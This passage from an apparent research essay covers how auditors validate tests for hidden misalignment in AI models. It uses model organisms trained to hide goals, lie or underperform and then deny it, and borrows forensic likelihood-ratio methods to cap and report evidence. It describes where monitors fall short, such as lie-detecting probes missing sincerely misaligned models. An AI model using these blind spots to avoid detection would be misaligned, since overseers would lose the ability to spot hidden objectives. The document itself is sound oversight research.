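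Another remedy is to match the models more closely. The paired controls that Kane and colleagues built had nearly the same training as their organisms, but both came from a model with 8 billion weights. In their test, the difference between organism and control was usually largest when 3–10% of the weights were free to change. An auditor can't assume that this range suits a much larger model, and choosing a new range would require organisms and controls of that size.

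A developer could repeat part of a large model's ordinary training twice, once with the original data and once with data altered to produce the behaviour. This would produce a model organism and a control that differ only in their training data. This would be expensive, and for most commercial models only the developer has the necessary data.

Researchers can at least check whether their organisms have become odd in other ways. Wang and colleagues propose comparing each organism with its base model on general knowledge, conversation, and how natural its reasoning and internal activity are. They found that moving an organism's weights partway back towards the base model made it more normal. In one example, keeping 80% of the weight change left the planted behaviour about as frequent as before.

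Adding ordinary data to the training seems less reliable. Minder and colleagues recommended it to weaken the artificial traces. But in eight comparisons by Szablewski and colleagues, it made the habit substantially harder for the oracle to find in two and easier in two, and it made no difference in the other four. Wang and colleagues found that adding general conversations made their organisms' reasoning less natural.

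If neither remedy is available, the auditor can narrow H1 to the kind of misalignment that the organisms represent. According to *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), every success of activation probes depends on the model lying. A model that sincerely believes its harmful aims are good might never trigger such a probe. The auditor could therefore define H1 as "the model is knowingly lying about its aims" and state that the result does not cover sincere models.

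A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a probe flags 90% of misaligned models that lie, 1% of sincere misaligned models and 1% of clean models, and that 40% of misaligned models lie. The table compares the narrow hypothesis with the broad one, that the model is misaligned, whether it lies or is sincere. H2 is that the model is clean.

| Result | LR for "misaligned and lying" | LR for "misaligned" |
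|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 37 |
| No alarm | 1/9.9 | 1/1.6 |

Under the broad hypothesis, an alarm is weaker evidence by a factor of about 2.5, but a clean result provides almost no evidence at all. An auditor would also have to guess the 40%, because it can't be estimated from any validation set of liars. Narrowing H1 avoids that guess, though it may leave the client's real question unanswered.

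### What imperfect organisms can still reveal

Organisms can expose a bad test even if they don't perfectly resemble deployed models. If a test can't find behaviours that researchers planted in fairly obvious ways, it probably won't find subtler ones that arose by accident. A test that gives false positives on simple clean controls is also unlikely to be safe on more complicated models. Minder and colleagues remain optimistic about using organisms to evaluate model diffing, if researchers make them more realistic.

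This seems like a good reason to keep using organisms, but it supports low LRs better than high ones. When a test performs badly on the validation set, the cap falls, and an auditor would need separate evidence to argue that the test works better on the model under investigation. Good performance raises the cap, but an auditor still has to show that the performance carries over to that model.

Even a failed test can mislead if the model organism is poor. Wang and colleagues examined 19 small organisms with a technique that translates internal activity into words. The technique generally worked better on organisms that had kept more of their base model's general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. A test that fails on damaged organisms might still work on an undamaged model, though the correlation does not prove that damage from training caused the failures.

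The organism may also lack the property the test is meant to detect. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of existing organisms and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. The organism on which the probe scored 63% was trained to do badly at mathematics in English and deny it. When Hollinsworth and colleagues added an example of the behaviour to the conversation, the AUROC rose to 93%. They suspect that without the example, the model did not necessarily believe it had the hidden goal. If it did not, its denials were not lies and the probe was right not to flag them, but a validation study would count each one as a miss.

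## Reporting a capped value and combining it with other evidence

Suppose an auditor has validated a test on 14 model organisms and 14 clean controls, and it separated the two groups completely. She runs it on a commercial model, and the LR system outputs 22,000. ELUB lowers this to 14. A reader who knows how the cap works can infer from a capped LR of 14 that the system's output was higher and that the validation data do not support reporting more. The reader cannot infer how much higher the output was, or whether the correct LR is above or below 14. (To keep the examples simple, assume that the validation models are independent of each other and resemble the commercial one.)

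### Three ways to report the same result

The shortest report gives only the number, as in "The LR is 14." A test validated on 5,000 controls might also give an LR of 14 because the result was unremarkable. More controls would barely change that LR but could change the auditor's capped LR much more. A presentation on the website of NIST, the US standards institute, makes a similar point about LRs that already allow for small samples. When such an LR is close to 1, it is unclear whether the evidence is weak or the data set is small. Anyone choosing between a better test and more controls needs to know which is the case.

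The auditor has no data to support any value above 14, and 14 itself could be too high, so the wording "at least 14" isn't justified, even though the system's output was higher. UK experts say "at least one billion" for DNA, but they have reasons to trust the larger values they leave out.

Suppose the test catches every misaligned model but also raises false alarms on 10% of clean ones, so the correct LR of an alarm is 10. Fourteen clean controls would still produce no false alarms 23% of the time, and the auditor would then report "at least 14" even though the correct LR is 10. To say "at least", she should use a confidence limit, which is about 5 for 14 controls without a false alarm.

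More controls could move the cap in either direction. If she tests another 86, making 100, and none causes a false alarm, the cap rises to 94. If six or more cause false alarms with LRs above 14, it falls below 14. Someone who considered every false alarm rate equally plausible at the start would put the chance of six or more at about 37%.

A fuller report gives the capped value, the uncapped output and the validation counts. It might read: "I report an LR of 14 in favour of the hypothesis that this model has the hidden objective. The software calculated 22,000, but I have tested it on only 14 models with the objective and 14 without. It made no errors, but that is too few models to support an LR above 14. The correct value could be higher or lower."

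The Forensic Science Regulator's *Guidance* (2026) on interpretation and communication asks for much the same from experts in England and Wales. They should give enough information about their evidence, including its limitations, for other experts to scrutinise it and for lawyers to cross-examine them effectively. If required, this information should include the data, the statistical methods and the results of validation tests.

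A reader of the fuller report may focus on the 22,000. But leaving it out would hide the effect of the cap from other experts, and nobody could recalculate the LR when more controls exist. The ELUB function of the Netherlands Forensic Institute outputs the system's own LRs with the bounds applied, so the auditor should save the original value as well. It seems best to put the 14 first and immediately explain why nobody should rely on the larger figure.

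### The effect on a decision

A capped LR combines with prior odds like any other LR. The following table compares the probabilities of misalignment that result from the capped and uncapped values.

| Prior odds of misalignment | Prior probability | With an LR of 14 | With an LR of 22,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 93% | 99.995% |
| 1 to 10 | 9% | 58% | 99.95% |
| 1 to 100 | 1% | 12% | 99.5% |
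| 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 96% |

The prior odds matter much more with the capped value than with the uncapped one, which leaves every reader in the table at least 96% sure of misalignment. With the capped value, a reader who starts at 1 to 10 ends up thinking misalignment more likely than not, while one who starts at 1 to 1,000 still thinks it very unlikely. If a developer will withdraw a model only when the probability of misalignment is at least 90%, an LR of 14 can justify withdrawal only if the probability was already at least 39% before the test.

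An auditor who screens thousands of AI models for a rare kind of misalignment should treat an LR of 14 as a reason for more tests. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* describes a similar search through 100,000 equally likely guns, where an LR of 10,000 for one gun gives only a 9% probability that it was the one used.

### Should the expert adjust the LR at all?

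Forensic statisticians disagree about whether an expert should adjust an LR for limited data. Some hold that a properly calculated LR needs no adjustment because it already expresses all of the expert's uncertainty. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* takes the view that probability is personal and that no uncertain event has a "correct" probability, so experts assign probabilities rather than estimate them.

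Slooten and Berger (2017), in *Response paper to "The likelihood of encapsulating all uncertainty"*, explain how a small sample affects the LR on this view. Suppose that a suspect and the person who left a stain share a trait, and that m people in a database have the trait and n do not. An expert who starts with all frequencies of the trait equally plausible gets

LR = (m + n + 3) / (m + 2).

With no database, the LR is 1.5. It is 8.5 if none of 14 people has the trait, and about 500 if none of 1,000 has it. The expert's uncertainty about the frequency has already lowered the LR, so Slooten and Berger think there is no further uncertainty in the LR to report.

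On this view, 22,000 was not the auditor's LR, because it came from fitted curves that she had no good reason to trust so far from the data. Once she allows for her doubts about the curves' shape, an LR of 14 reasonably expresses what she believes. It is also close to the 15 that a score above all 14 controls can support by itself. The cap is a rough substitute for the averaging that the LR system left out.

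In *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?*, Morrison and Enzinger (2016) reject personal probabilities as the basis for an expert's LR. They argue that once the expert has specified the hypotheses, the relevant population and the measurements, the LR has a true but unknown value, which the expert estimates from a sample. In their view, the expert should report how precise the estimate is, as scientists do with other estimates. They acknowledge that an interval requires an arbitrary choice of level, such as 95% or 99%.

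Morrison (2017) continues the argument in a second paper with the same title. He points to the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which require expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts or data and on reliable methods, and concludes that courts need more than an expert's personal belief. As a practical compromise, he suggests that experts report a single value, shrunk towards 1 by whichever method performs best in tests, because courts may find this easier to handle than a distribution.

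The compromise determines what number to report, but a single number doesn't show the data and assumptions behind it. Slooten and Berger discuss an example from Martire and colleagues in which an unknown offender spells "colour" the British way, and so does a suspect from the UK. One expert finds that 3 of 497 writers in a database use "colour". Another assumes that people use this spelling if and only if they come from the UK, and so can count the 98 British people among 9,997. The formula gives both experts an LR of 100.

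Now suppose that 100 new records arrive, containing between zero and four British people who write "colour". The expert with 9,997 records will revise the LR to between 97 and 101, while the expert with 497 will revise it to between 67 and 120. Slooten and Berger use this spread to show how much the LR may change with new data and to help decide whether to collect more. They don't regard it as uncertainty about the present LR. A reader who sees only the number 100 cannot work out this spread. Slooten and Berger want experts to make their data, model and assumptions available.

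### Whose likelihood ratio is it?

The more basic objection, that a juror needs her own LR, goes back to *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (Lund and Iyer, 2017). Lund and Iyer found no basis in Bayesian decision theory for replacing her LR with the expert's, adjusted or not.

One reason is that H2 usually covers several possibilities, and readers may weight them differently. Suppose the test catches every misaligned model, but also raises false alarms on 1% of ordinary clean models and 20% of clean models trained to play deceptive characters. A reader who thinks 10% of clean commercial models have had such training expects an overall false alarm rate of 2.9%, which gives an alarm an LR of about 34. A second reader who thinks half of them have had it expects a rate of 10.5%, which gives an LR of about 9.5. The two readers agree about every measured rate, but the auditor's LR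 of 14 is too low for the first and too high for the second.

Lund and Iyer therefore want any reported LR to come with several ranges of values, each showing what other reasonable models would give under a stricter or looser definition of "reasonable". For the score of 5 in the earlier example with ten cases per group, the range would be 790 to 3.3 million if we accept only normal curves, and extend down to 56 if we also accept the Bayesian model. With no assumption about the curves, the 95% confidence limit is about 4. A reader could see from these figures that most of the 3.3 million came from the assumptions.

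In their later work, Lund and Iyer argued that validation studies should let recipients interpret an expert's opinion for themselves. Recipients don't have to adopt that opinion as their own, however much validation data there is. Lund and Iyer describe deciding how much data to collect as a matter of costs and benefits.

Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018) argued in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"* that Lund and Iyer were attacking a straw man. They agreed that jurors must form their own LRs, and said that to their knowledge nobody had ever recommended otherwise. In their account, the expert explains the LR, the methods and their validation, and is then cross-examined. The jury may accept, reject or modify the expert's LR. They also denied that an LR has a "true value", since the expert's LR and the juror's LR each describe a state of knowledge. Aitken, Nordgaard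 and colleagues (2018) criticised Lund and Iyer's claim about decision theory in a separate commentary.

Gittelson and colleagues welcomed sensitivity analysis, which shows how the LR changes with the assumptions, but said it was already normal practice. They added that the choice of model often accounts for only a small part of the possible variation. They worried more that courts might abandon LRs and return to unqualified statements that two samples match. A party in an Australian case had used Lund and Iyer's argument 11 days after it appeared.

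These writers disagree less about practice than about philosophy, because they all want the recipient to learn where the LR came from. But the reply by Gittelson and colleagues depends on a courtroom, where a lawyer can ask how many cases the expert tested. Readers of a published audit of an AI model may be unable to question the auditor, so the counts and the uncapped output belong in the report itself, whichever theory of probability the auditor prefers.

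### How lay people understand likelihood ratios

A careful report helps only if people understand it. In *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025) reviewed 17 papers on how lay people respond to LRs. Many of the experiments measured people's odds on a hypothesis before and after they received an expert's LR. Dividing the later odds by the earlier ones gives the "effective" LR, the one people acted on.

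Effective LRs were nearly always weaker than the ones the experts presented, and usually much weaker. When experts presented an LR of one million, the median effective LR was often below ten. For an LR of 25, which is fairly close to the auditor's 14, the medians in one paper were between 4.5 and 9. A reader who started with prior odds of 1 to 10 and treated the 14 as 5 would arrive at a probability of 33% instead of 58%.

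People generally gave more weight to higher LRs, but the increase may have come in a single step. One experiment used LRs of 5, 55, 550, 5,500 and 550,000. Average responses to 5 and 55 were about the same, and so were average responses to the three higher values. Morrison and colleagues suggest that people may distinguish only between LRs above and below a threshold somewhere between 100 and 450. If so, capping an LR of 22,000 at 14 would change how people respond, but quadrupling the number of organisms and controls to raise the cap from 14 to 56 might not.

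Caps are still useful even though people already discount large LRs, because an audience that isn't told the number of validation cases cannot adjust its discount to that number. The averages also hide large differences between individuals. Some of the discounting may be sensible, so a low effective LR does not prove misunderstanding. In one paper, participants gave the same LR less weight when it concerned shoe prints than when it concerned DNA. In another, participants who thought better of the expert's testimony had higher effective LRs.

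Experts sometimes report a likelihood ratio (LR) in words instead of as a number. On a scale that Morrison and colleagues adapted from European guidelines, an LR of 14 counts as "moderate support" and one of 22,000 as "very strong support". Several existing suites of model organisms allow caps of only 5 or 6, which would count as "weak support", a phrase that readers can misinterpret. In one experiment, 64% of the people who read that evidence gave "weak or limited" support to a hypothesis treated it as evidence *against* the hypothesis. The share was 32% among people who saw the whole verbal scale and 13% among those who read a numerical LR. An auditor with a low cap should therefore give the number.

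Reporting a number carries a different risk, which is that readers will commit the prosecutor's fallacy and mistake the LR for the posterior odds. A reader who does this with an LR of 14 will think the probability of misalignment is 93%, even if the prior odds were 1 to 1,000 and the correct probability is 1.4%. The Forensic Science Regulator advises experts to make clear that their opinion does not indicate which hypothesis is more likely to be true.

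Explanations may not help much, however. In an experiment with video testimony, 17% of participants who heard no explanation of LRs gave answers consistent with the fallacy, compared with 13% of those who heard one. Only 2 of 272 participants without the explanation and 7 of 232 with it updated their odds as Bayes' rule requires. These figures exclude answers that fit both the fallacy and correct reasoning. Charts for converting prior probabilities into posterior ones did not bring people closer to Bayes' rule in the two papers that allowed a clear comparison.

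Morrison and colleagues conclude that existing research does not show which format is best. They recommend that future experiments use numerical LRs, explain how the expert validated the system, and present only values that the validation results support. None of the 17 papers tested a report with both a capped and an uncapped value, so we don't know how many readers would ignore the capped value of 14 and remember the uncapped value of 22,000.

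### Two tests on the same models

An auditor will rarely rely on a single test. Suppose she has a behavioural test, based on the model's answers to questions, and an interpretability test, based on its internal activity. She validates both on the same 14 organisms and 14 controls, and each test completely separates the two groups. Both tests then give the commercial model an LR far above the cap of 14, so she reports 14 for each.

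Multiplying these two LRs of 14 would give 196, which is more than 14 controls can support. With prior odds of 1 to 10, an LR of 196 would raise the probability of misalignment to 95%, compared with 58% for a single LR of 14. Five such tests would give an LR of 537,824 from the same 14 controls.

The correct rule for combining two results is

LR for both results = LR for the behavioural result × LR for the interpretability result *among models with that behavioural result*.

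To calculate the last term, the auditor needs to know how often clean models that raise an alarm on the behavioural test also raise one on the interpretability test. She can't estimate this from her controls, because none of them caused a false alarm. The second 14 comes from controls that passed the behavioural test, and clean models that fail it may raise alarms on the interpretability test at a different rate.

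She can avoid this problem by treating the two tests as a single test. Fourteen controls have taken the combined test without a false alarm, so the cap is 14. To support a combined LR of 196 with 14 organisms, she would need 209 controls without a false alarm.

Multiplying the LRs of two tests can greatly overstate the evidence if the tests share a cause of false alarms. Suppose 5% of clean models have had some unusual but harmless training that always sets off both tests. The other 95% set off each test 1% of the time, independently. Each test then has a false alarm rate of about 6% and, if it catches every misaligned model, an LR of about 17. Multiplying the two gives about 280. But about 5% of clean models set off both tests, so the correct LR for two alarms is only about 20, and the second alarm adds little to the first. A set of 14 controls has a 49% chance of including none of these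 unusual models, so an auditor could easily miss the problem.

A second test can still be worth running. Suppose each test raises one false alarm, on a different control, with an LR above 7. Each test alone then has a cap of 7. If the auditor decided in advance to count only a double alarm as positive, the combined test has no false alarms. Its cap is 14 if all the organisms set off both tests, or 12 if two of them fail to. Both values are above 7 but well below 49, the product of the separate caps. More generally, she can use one LR system to calculate a single LR from both scores, then apply ELUB to the result.

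Even a cap on the combined LR can be too lenient when the tests disagree. Suppose the behavioural test outputs 22,000 and the interpretability test outputs 1/10. Multiplying them gives 2,200, which the cap lowers to 14. The auditor would then report the same LR as if both tests had indicated misalignment. The interpretability result would have no effect, even though 1/10 is within the range her data support. If none of the 28 validation models produced such a conflict, she has little basis for interpreting it and should report the disagreement itself.

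Forensic scientists have a similar difficulty with several traces from one crime scene. If two stains come from the same person, a match with the second adds little to a match with the first, but the expert often doesn't know how many people left them. *Combining multiple pieces of evidence using a lower bound for the LR* (2018) warns that reporting a separate LR for each trace loses information about how the traces depend on each other and leaves the court with a difficult calculation. For cases where a full combined analysis would take too many resources, it proposes a lower bound for the combined LR that holds for any prior probabilities for the number of sources. Unlike ELUB, which allows for small samples, this bound allows for unknown dependence between traces.

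Two tests cannot both raise a false alarm more often than either does alone. If their false alarm rates are 5% and 2% and both catch every misaligned model, the LR for a double alarm is at least 1/0.02 = 50, however closely the tests depend on each other. If the tests are independent, it is 1,000. This calculation requires the true rates, which 14 controls cannot establish, but it shows that without evidence of independence, the safe choice is the larger of the two LRs, not their product.

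### Tests with separate controls

If the auditor instead validates the behavioural test on one set of 14 organisms and 14 controls and the interpretability test on another set of the same size, the product of 196 may look better founded because it draws on 28 controls. Using separate sets does make it less likely that one lucky sample will inflate both tests' results. In the example with the unusual training, the chance that neither set of controls includes a model with that training is 24%, compared with 49% for a single set.

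But using different controls does not make the tests independent. Multiplying the LRs is correct only if clean models that set off one test are no more likely than other clean models to set off the other. The same must hold for misaligned models. Separate validation sets cannot be used to check either assumption, because no model has taken both tests. In the example, the correct LR for two alarms is still 20.

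The auditor would learn more by running both tests on all 28 organisms and all 28 controls. If the combined test completely separated the organisms from the controls, its cap would be 28, and she might also find a control that sets off both tests. If she cannot run both tests on all of them, perhaps because two laboratories hold the models, she can report the two LRs of 14 separately and warn readers that nobody has checked whether it is safe to multiply them.
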